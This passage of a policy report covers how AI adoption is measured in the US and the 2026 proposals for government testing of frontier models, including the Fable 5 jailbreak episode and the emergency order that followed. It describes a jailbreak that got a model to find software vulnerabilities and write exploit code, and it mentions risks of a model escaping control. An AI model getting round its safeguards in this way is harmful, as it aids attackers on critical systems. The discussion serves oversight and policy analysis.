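Figures on use can also show that a country is adopting AI too slowly. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies mainly by spreading them through many industries, rather than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but in Ding's account the United States pulled ahead because its firms adopted machine tools across manufacturing and its colleges trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. A government that accepts this argument will worry about low adoption even if its laboratories have the best models. But the changes Ding describes took decades, so they are a poor guide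 if a lead of a year or two in AI could give one country a decisive military advantage.

### How each instrument produces its number

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025, and that about a tenth of those did not know whether their firm used AI. The share saying yes stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the survey results, shows that the share had reached 25 per cent by 1 November.

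The Bureau also surveys households, but takes much longer to publish the results. It surveyed about 30,000 households in June 2025 and published their answers ten months later, according to the Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that searching for information is the most common use of AI, and that 4.5 per cent of adults say they use AI instead of hiring somebody.

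Surveys of workers come mostly from outside government. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the quarterly Real-Time Population Survey, which asks employed adults, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" By May 2026, 45 per cent said yes, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI, and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28 per cent use it at least weekly.

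Official labour statistics count jobs, hours and wages, so they can show that firms are employing fewer programmers, but not whether AI is the reason. The closest official evidence is a question about AI's effect on a firm's total employment over six months, which the Census Bureau has twice added to its business survey. In the round that ended in February 2026, 2.3 per cent reported an increase, 2.0 per cent a decrease and 95.7 per cent no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

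These are percentages of firms, not jobs. If one company cuts 1,000 jobs and ten shops each hire one person, the survey records ten increases and one decrease, despite a net loss of 990 jobs. The risk of missing such losses is real, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that firms using AI in more parts of the business were more likely to report cuts.

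AI companies can observe use without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies that sort samples of conversations by subject or task. But as Equitable Growth notes, researchers usually classify chats without knowing the user's occupation. A question about a lease could come from a lawyer, a landlord or a student. Each company also sees only its own customers, so its data omits anyone running a downloaded open-weight model.

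Payment records have similar gaps. Ramp, which handles corporate spending, counts how many of its business customers pay an AI company. More than half did in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The count leaves out businesses that use only free tools or AI features inside other software.

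| Instrument | Who is in the count | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Firms with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 |
| Census household survey | Adults, answering for their household | Any use, past two months | 57%, June 2025 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Employed adults aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI for the job | 45%, May 2026 |
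| Gallup | Employees | At least weekly use | 28%, reported October 2026 |
| Ramp's payment records | Ramp's business customers | Paying for an AI product | More than half, September 2026 |

### Why the figures differ

Ramp's customers are evidently not typical of American business. In September 2026, the share of them paying for AI was twice the Census Bureau's figure for the share of all firms using it.

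Most American firms are small, but most people work for large ones, which use AI more. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms and 56.2 per cent of employment. In late 2025, the Census Bureau found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, while a Federal Reserve survey of executives implied that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that used it. Allen thinks differences in who was sampled and counted probably explain much of this gap.

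The Census working paper suggests that they explain less than that, since weighting the Bureau's own answers by employment raised the figure from 18 per cent to 32 per cent, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. The rest probably comes from how people understood the question and who answered it. Allen suggests that businesses may still take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say they use AI. Workers also use AI without any decision by the firm. In the working paper, 23 per cent of firms had workers using AI in their tasks, while 18 per cent said the business itself used it.

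Changes in wording make trends harder to read. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question, reported use in manufacturing jumped by 159 per cent, presumably because factories had been using AI in the office rather than on the production line. A government shutdown had also halted the survey for six weeks just before the change, so some of the jump may be real growth. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart by the investment firm Apollo that appeared to show AI use at large companies declining in September 2025, when it was around 12 per cent. A year later, under the broader question, it was about 40 per cent.

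On 19 October 2026 the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", to comply with the presidential order that replaced the term. The national figure fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent and then rose to 25.0, so the new wording does not seem to have confused many people. The health care figure fell by three points, but it had fallen by as much in February, when the wording did not change.

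Frequency of use makes the biggest difference. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total. If 40 of them use AI for 5 per cent of their time, or two hours each, they use it for 80 hours altogether, so 40 per cent of workers use AI, but for only 2 per cent of all working hours. If they began using it for half their time, the share of all hours would rise to 20 per cent, but a survey that asked only whether people used AI would show no change.

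The Real-Time Population Survey, which does ask about hours, found that 39.2 per cent of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, and that it assisted 6.3 per cent of all work hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. This share of hours is well above the 0.5 to 3.5 per cent that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for August 2024, though part of the difference may come from the method, since the survey's own series starts at 4.1 per cent. The average weekly user had AI assistance for about 16 per cent of their work hours (6.3 divided by 39.2), compared with 15 per cent in 2024, so most of the growth has come from new users rather than heavier use.

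Even hours of use are becoming a poor measure of intensity, because they count only the time people spend. If a programmer spends ten minutes setting up an AI agent that then works all night, only the ten minutes are counted. Allen recommends more research on how many *tokens* (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) customers buy. He notes that heavy consumption in a few fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the current investment in AI.

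### Do the figures give any warning?

The surveys mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that use of AI lags behind what it can do. Researchers often predict AI's effects by scoring how much of each occupation's work a model could do. Equitable Growth reports that such scores predict 61 per cent adoption among medical secretaries, but only 16.8 per cent use AI. The secretaries handle sensitive records, which may explain the difference. Special education teachers, however, use AI about twice as much as predicted. Officials who looked only at what models can do would have misjudged adoption in both groups.

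The effects of adoption also take time to appear. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. Both groups answered before 2026's strongest models were released.

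Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In 2023, firms expected much faster growth than occurred. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 per cent were. Officials can therefore use the Census survey to predict how many firms will use AI roughly six months ahead, which helps them plan training. The survey cannot predict how AI will affect those firms.

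### What the surveys miss

Census surveys of business AI use do not cover criminals, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption by organisations need not delay attackers. A country could have low and stable business use while attacks on its hospitals doubled. Incident reports and police records are better evidence of such attacks.

Surveys of firms are equally uninformative about the laboratories that build AI. If the Census Bureau asked OpenAI whether it uses AI, the company's yes would count the same as a yes from a dentist who uses a chatbot to book appointments. Narayanan named the automation of AI research by AI as a reason to doubt the normal technology framework, and this could happen inside one or two companies without changing the national figure. The quarterly questionnaire that Frazier and Rozenshtein propose for leading laboratories would be much more useful here, especially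 if it included a question about how much of their research AI already does.

High adoption is not evidence that AI works well. Adoption statistics would have included a hospital that relied on Epic's faulty sepsis tool in the same way as any other user.

### Plans to collect more

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their call for "better federal data collection on AI's labor market impact". Besides oversight of frontier developers, the draft has a title on the workforce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would:

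1. make the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics add or improve AI questions in several large surveys within a year, including one on how Americans use their time;
2. let AI developers and the companies that deploy AI share anonymised usage data with the government voluntarily;
3. require employers announcing a mass layoff to say when AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate its share of the job losses;
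4. have the Labor Department forecast employment in at least 15 AI-sensitive occupations, publish the forecasts and check their accuracy;
5. create a research hub on AI and work, and let the department hire up to 20 AI experts.

The survey questions are probably the most valuable part, because they would cover people whom no single AI company serves. Because data sharing would be voluntary, companies could withhold unflattering data. The layoff notices have a larger gap, because a firm that stops hiring junior staff without dismissing anyone has nothing to announce. Employers would also decide whether AI was a substantial factor, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Scoring the forecasts is a good idea because it would show whether officials' understanding of AI was improving, though governments seldom do it.

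Britain already asks some of the harder questions about AI adoption. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) covers the share of staff using AI, how often firms use it and how much they spend on it.

Adding survey questions will help less if statisticians cannot publish detailed answers. A Commerce Department order limits the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to two of the oldest and crudest methods of protecting respondents' privacy, according to APDU (2026), an association of public data users. If the agencies must therefore withhold more detail, the first data to disappear from the tables will probably be those on small occupations and industries, where AI's effects may well show up before they reach the national average.

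People with no commitment to diffusion plans also want adoption figures. Allen's reasons for tracking adoption include judging how AI affects jobs and productivity and whether the huge investment in AI can last. Both questions matter to any central bank. Investors read the same series, as Apollo's chart shows. Advocates of race plans can take Ding's argument as a reason to measure adoption at home and in rival countries. Advocates of a halt have less use for the data, because they fear a system that could become dangerous inside a laboratory before any ordinary business adopts it.

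## How can a state test frontier models without a veto over them?

Adoption surveys cannot detect a model that becomes dangerous before any business uses it. To detect one, officials have to test models themselves or have someone else do it. American politicians, companies and policy writers have proposed several ways to test *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. The proposals differ mainly in what officials could do about a bad result.

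Under CAISI's agreements and OpenAI's plan for compulsory tests, the developer still decides whether to release a model. The FRONTIER Act, two proposals from Anthropic and a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let somebody stop a release, but under very different conditions.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI tests a model before release only if the developer offers it. NIST says the agreements with developers allow tests in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST has announced no deadline for the tests, and says only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements".

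CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, but that count does not measure their influence. NIST did not announce how many of the models were unreleased when CAISI tested them, or how often a developer changed a product as a result.

On the day of that announcement, *Kicking the Tires* (2026), by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed a voluntary testing period. The New York Times had reported that the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give it "first access" to models with strong hacking abilities. Ball and Frazier thought it was unclear what law would let a president compel laboratories to give that access. They suggested that laboratories could choose to share a model with CAISI if it had materially new capabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could then fund work to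 help local governments, companies and others protect themselves.

One argument is that a laboratory would agree to testing to avoid a public backlash for knowingly releasing a model that threatened critical systems, and that agreeing might also head off heavier rules. Voluntary testing of this kind works partly because developers expect worse consequences if they refuse.

Four weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text, which tells several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It would work like this:

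1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
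4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that people who defend important systems can use the model early.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the 30 days as a period before general release, and says lobbying reportedly cut it from 90. In the order itself, the period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which could be well before the public does. Defenders might therefore have more than 30 days to prepare. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials one day would still comply.

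The order attaches no penalty to a high score. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits how officials may use that section but does not stop them from using other powers. Soon after the signing, the administration ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

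### Compulsory tests, with the developer free to release

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on the day Trump signed the order. It proposes that, once CAISI has enough skilled staff and equipment, the law should require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. The testers would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product that customers will use. They could recommend changes but not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

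OpenAI leaves the length of the test to Congress but wants a fixed deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The plan would therefore block release, but the block would expire automatically.

A bad result would have some consequences, because customers and journalists could read it and OpenAI opposes any blanket protection from liability for severe harms. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to keep frontier systems off government computers unless they have undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model after a missed deadline might still need the evaluation to sell to the government, so it would have a reason to cooperate.

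The deadline rule has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the plan's title, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If the agency can properly test ten models in a quarter and developers submit fifteen, either five go untested or all fifteen are tested less thoroughly. Developers would not need to coordinate to cause such a surge, since they already tend to hurry when a rival is about to release something.

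Khan would prefer a limited extension when the government misses a testing deadline. Under OpenAI's rule, a missed deadline means the public gets an untested model, while under an extension the developer loses weeks of sales. A hostile administration could also use extensions to hold up a company by understaffing the testing office. Allowing only one extension, of fixed length, would limit that abuse and still give the testers more time.

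Khan estimates that the draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but more money would be of limited help. Testing a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the harder problems are hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and building secure facilities for classified work.

A test before release also doesn't cover what a company does with a model it hasn't released, as in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's plan handles this separately, through private assessors certified by CAISI who would periodically examine internal use, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Khan questions whether the country needs a new industry of assessors when there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government staff could probably start sooner, and their income would not depend on the companies they examined.

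### Audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act combines regular private audits with a power to stop a model in an emergency. Representative Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

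The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require a yearly outside audit of every frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its published safety rules. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety rules, monitoring and safeguards were good enough for models on sale and for those used internally. At least every six months, it would report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the IVO another seven to say whether that was adequate. The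 developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The IVO would examine the company continuously, so the bill does not require it to test each model before release. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably for AI catastrophes. Two honest auditors could examine the same model and disagree widely. The bill leaves the department to turn the standard into rules that auditors could apply consistently.

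The bill makes the IVO's judgement matter by linking it to section 8. Suppose an IVO decides on 1 March that a model poses an imminent risk of a cyberattack that would kill hundreds of people. The process could then run as follows:

1. The IVO must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 4 March.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time.
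3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
5. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional one lapses. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 more, as often as new findings support it.

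The Secretary can begin without a referral from an IVO. An order could keep a model off the market for 135 days before its first renewal, and the bill sets no limit on renewals.

Courts would have a fairly small role. Until a final order followed, a developer could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the final order aside if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. For up to 45 days, the main check on the Secretary would be a hearing that the Secretary's own department ran. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

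The bill would also restrain the government by making Section 8 the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop a restriction imposed outside Section 8. However, this limit applies only to actions based substantially on that risk, so an official who cited a different reason might avoid it.

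The bill would also create a register of large developers. A large developer could not build, release or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. This differs from licensing because the bill gives officials no stated power to reject an accurate statement, which covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

The main gap concerns models with open weights. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, and would normally cover versions they had retrained. It could not remove copies that other people had already downloaded. To contain an open model, the Secretary would have to act before release, but the bill does not make a developer wait for an auditor before publishing weights. A developer below the $5 billion threshold would have no IVO.

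### Blocking a model only through a court

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would examine the laboratories periodically and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

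So far this resembles the FRONTIER Act, but the department could not issue an order itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public.

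Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The omission would probably matter little in a clear case, because the department would already have shown an imminent risk of mass casualties, but it could decide a doubtful case in the developer's favour. A judge without technical training would also have to settle a disagreement between experts quickly, with no duty to give weight to the views of the model's testers.

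The draft's rules for evaluators are a bigger weakness. The evaluators would register with the department but certify their own qualifications. Laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft gives the department no power to respond by setting standards. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

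Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

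### No release without a test

Anthropic had taken a tougher position in June, when Amodei wrote that AI models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The policy framework published with the essay is less strict. Anthropic (2026) says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it gives lawmakers several methods to choose from and suggests they could begin with a lighter one.

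The most developed item on the menu is review by a government agency. The agency could act in four situations:

1. the developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation;
2. the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
3. the evaluator had too little time or access;
4. the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

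If the agency found a problem, it could fine the developer, bar the developer from releasing more models until the problem was corrected or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could limit these powers by requiring the agency to go to court, or by forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk.

This is only partly like an aircraft inspection, because a developer could release a new model between reviews. An evaluator would regularly review the company's risk reports, which would come out at least every six months. Anthropic told Politico that the October draft represented the framework. The draft kept the option of enforcement through a court but left out the framework's ideas for controlling the quality of evaluators, including licensing them, rating them on the rigour of their reasoning and assigning the best ones to companies at random.

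The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would tie testing more closely to release. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not release such a model unless they took part and handed over what officials asked for, which could include the weights and training data. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill counts publishing a model's weights as a release, so open developers would have to take part too. As introduced, it required developers to take part before release but not to reach a pass mark, though officials could still delay a release by asking for more material.

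| | What starts the process | Time limit | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The developer offers a model | None announced | Voluntary changes |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer asks whether its model meets the NSA's threshold | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nothing binding |
| OpenAI's proposal | A planned public release | Set by Congress; the developer may release if CAISI misses it | Published findings and the developer's reply |
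| FRONTIER Act, July text | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | The Secretary suspends or restricts the model |
| Anthropic's October draft | A petition by the Commerce Department | Evaluators report within 72 hours | A court may block the model |
| Anthropic's June framework | One of four violations | Risk reports at least every six months | Fines or a ban on further releases |
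| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A planned release, open or closed | None for finishing a test | No release without taking part |

### What testers may not see

If testers have no legal right of access, the developer decides which version of a model to hand over, when to do it and whether to remove the safeguards. Officials can turn down a poor offer, but then they learn nothing. A company whose own tests gave worrying results has the most reason to offer less, so the models officials get to test in time may be the least worrying ones.

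Developers also suffer when the terms are vague. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in July that the government was testing models before it had finished the framework, and he asked for consistent standards and timelines. A company that doesn't know how long a test will last can hardly plan a release around it, and may offer its next model later.

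A legal right of access solves much of this. The FRONTIER Act would entitle an IVO to unredacted records, staff and systems, and require it to report any material limits on what it could see. But the developer would choose the IVO, and would be tempted to pick a lenient one. To deter leniency, the bill would make the Commerce Department revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had warned the developer and proposed an adequate fix. The bill relies heavily on this threat because it protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Yet the department may discover a lenient audit only after something has gone wrong. Random assignment, an idea from Anthropic's June framework, would address the problem earlier because the developer could not choose its auditor.

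Even with full access, a test covers only the risks it was designed to measure. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures only hacking ability. A model that scores below the NSA's threshold could still be excellent at helping someone make a biological weapon, and the order would give the government no reason to check. OpenAI and Anthropic would add tests for biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates research. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, so Congress could require those tests before anyone knew what they should contain.

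Even when testers check for a particular risk, a clean result cannot rule it out. Suppose they try 300 times to get a model to carry out a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still give attackers about 1,000 successes in a million similar attempts. More test attempts would narrow the range of plausible rates, but would not cover methods the testers never thought of.

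The result also depends on the version tested. CAISI often tests models without safeguards, which shows what they can do. OpenAI wants officials to judge the product with its safeguards on, which is closer to what customers use. For an open-weight model, testing without safeguards is more useful because users can remove them. For a hosted model, officials need both tests, since the difference between the results shows how much the model's safety depends on safeguards that somebody might break.

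### Which designs could a diffusion advocate accept?

Voluntary testing is the easiest kind to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor gave qualified support to the rumoured version of the executive order, and some signatories of the July letter on open weights already have agreements with CAISI.

OpenAI's plan should also be tolerable to them. Like a licensing law, it has two of the three features that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as warning signs, but no developer would lose the right to release a model. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a short compulsory hold would grow longer. The automatic expiry that Khan criticises addresses that fear well, because officials could not extend the hold without a new law. OpenAI signed the July letter less than eight weeks after publishing the plan, so it evidently saw no conflict between compulsory tests and support for open models.

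The FRONTIER Act is less clear-cut. Its audits fit the diffusion advocates' wish for transparency and apply only to companies that spend heavily on AI. Its emergency orders are much harder to accept, since one official could stop a model for weeks before a court reviewed the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who favour extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, and the bill sets fairly precise limits, except that it allows unlimited renewals. It would also replace some of the improvised federal action that they distrust. Someone who expects presidents to restrict models anyway has a good reason to prefer a written procedure with deadlines.

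Anthropic's October draft goes further to protect developers from officials, and Judge Lin's ruling on the Anthropic blacklisting shows why that protection can matter. Its weakness, for people who want a better-informed state, is that evaluators would certify themselves and work to no official standard, so the government could trust little of what they reported. Combining the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors with the draft's court would suit the diffusion advocates better than either bill does. This combination would be slower in an emergency, unless the court could issue a temporary order within a day or two.

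Most of them, including Narayanan and Kapoor and Andreessen Horowitz, would reject a rule that forbids release before a test. The July letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and a test before release cannot show such harms. Buterin, who defended California's SB 1047 against some of its critics, is a partial exception.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would be especially unwelcome because it covers open releases. A small group that adapts a published model might lack the staff to deal with the Department of Energy, but few such groups could afford to train a model above the bill's threshold. The companies that can afford it would find the tests much easier to handle. And only a test before release could lead them to withhold the weights of an open-weight model.

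## Did voluntary testing stay voluntary in 2026?

Federal testing of frontier models stayed voluntary in law, but by the end of June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back their strongest models until federal officials were satisfied. To bring this about, officials used private requests and an export-control order rather than the testing programme. Government tests had more to do with lifting the restrictions than with imposing them.

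### From a request to a shelved order

In April Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release widely. It then planned to add about 70 companies, bringing the total to roughly 120 organisations. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) says The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 29 April.

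Officials reportedly feared that the model would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and the government at once. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and described its talks with the government as collaborative. The objection did not last long, and by early June about 200 firms had access, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

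CAISI announced its new testing agreements on 5 May. The next day, the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said the White House was studying an order under which developers would release risky models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

The draft order was far milder than that. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, had phoned Trump that morning, reportedly to pass on the industry's worry that voluntary review could become licensing. Trump said he did not want to endanger the American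 lead over China. Yet the draft already contained the disclaimer of licensing that became section 3(c) of the signed order.

The draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that pace, CAISI could have had all six waiting at once. Trump also faced pressure in the other direction from Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies, who had just asked him to make testing compulsory.

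Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June, without a public ceremony. It cut the 90 days to 30, Tom's Hardware reports. Sacks now defended the order, saying it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only trusted partners working on cyber defence could use it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

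Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that on Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

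Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of how much warning Anthropic had. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning asking the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to comply in a 1 p.m. call, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody.

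The Commerce Department did not publish the directive. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority for it. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but they usually concern particular customers, and none had previously applied to every foreigner in the world.

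The directive may have been based partly on a government test. A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, a website relaying Politico's reporting. This check could show that the jailbreak worked. To show that it made attackers more dangerous, officials would also have had to try the same tasks on other models, which is the marginal-risk test that open-source advocates recommend.

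Anthropic ran that comparison afterwards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government offered no competing explanation. A month later, the government had still not officially explained what prompted the directive or why it had ended.

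Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

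In between, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the government had just treated as a national security threat, and officials should have consulted them first.

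### OpenAI waits as well

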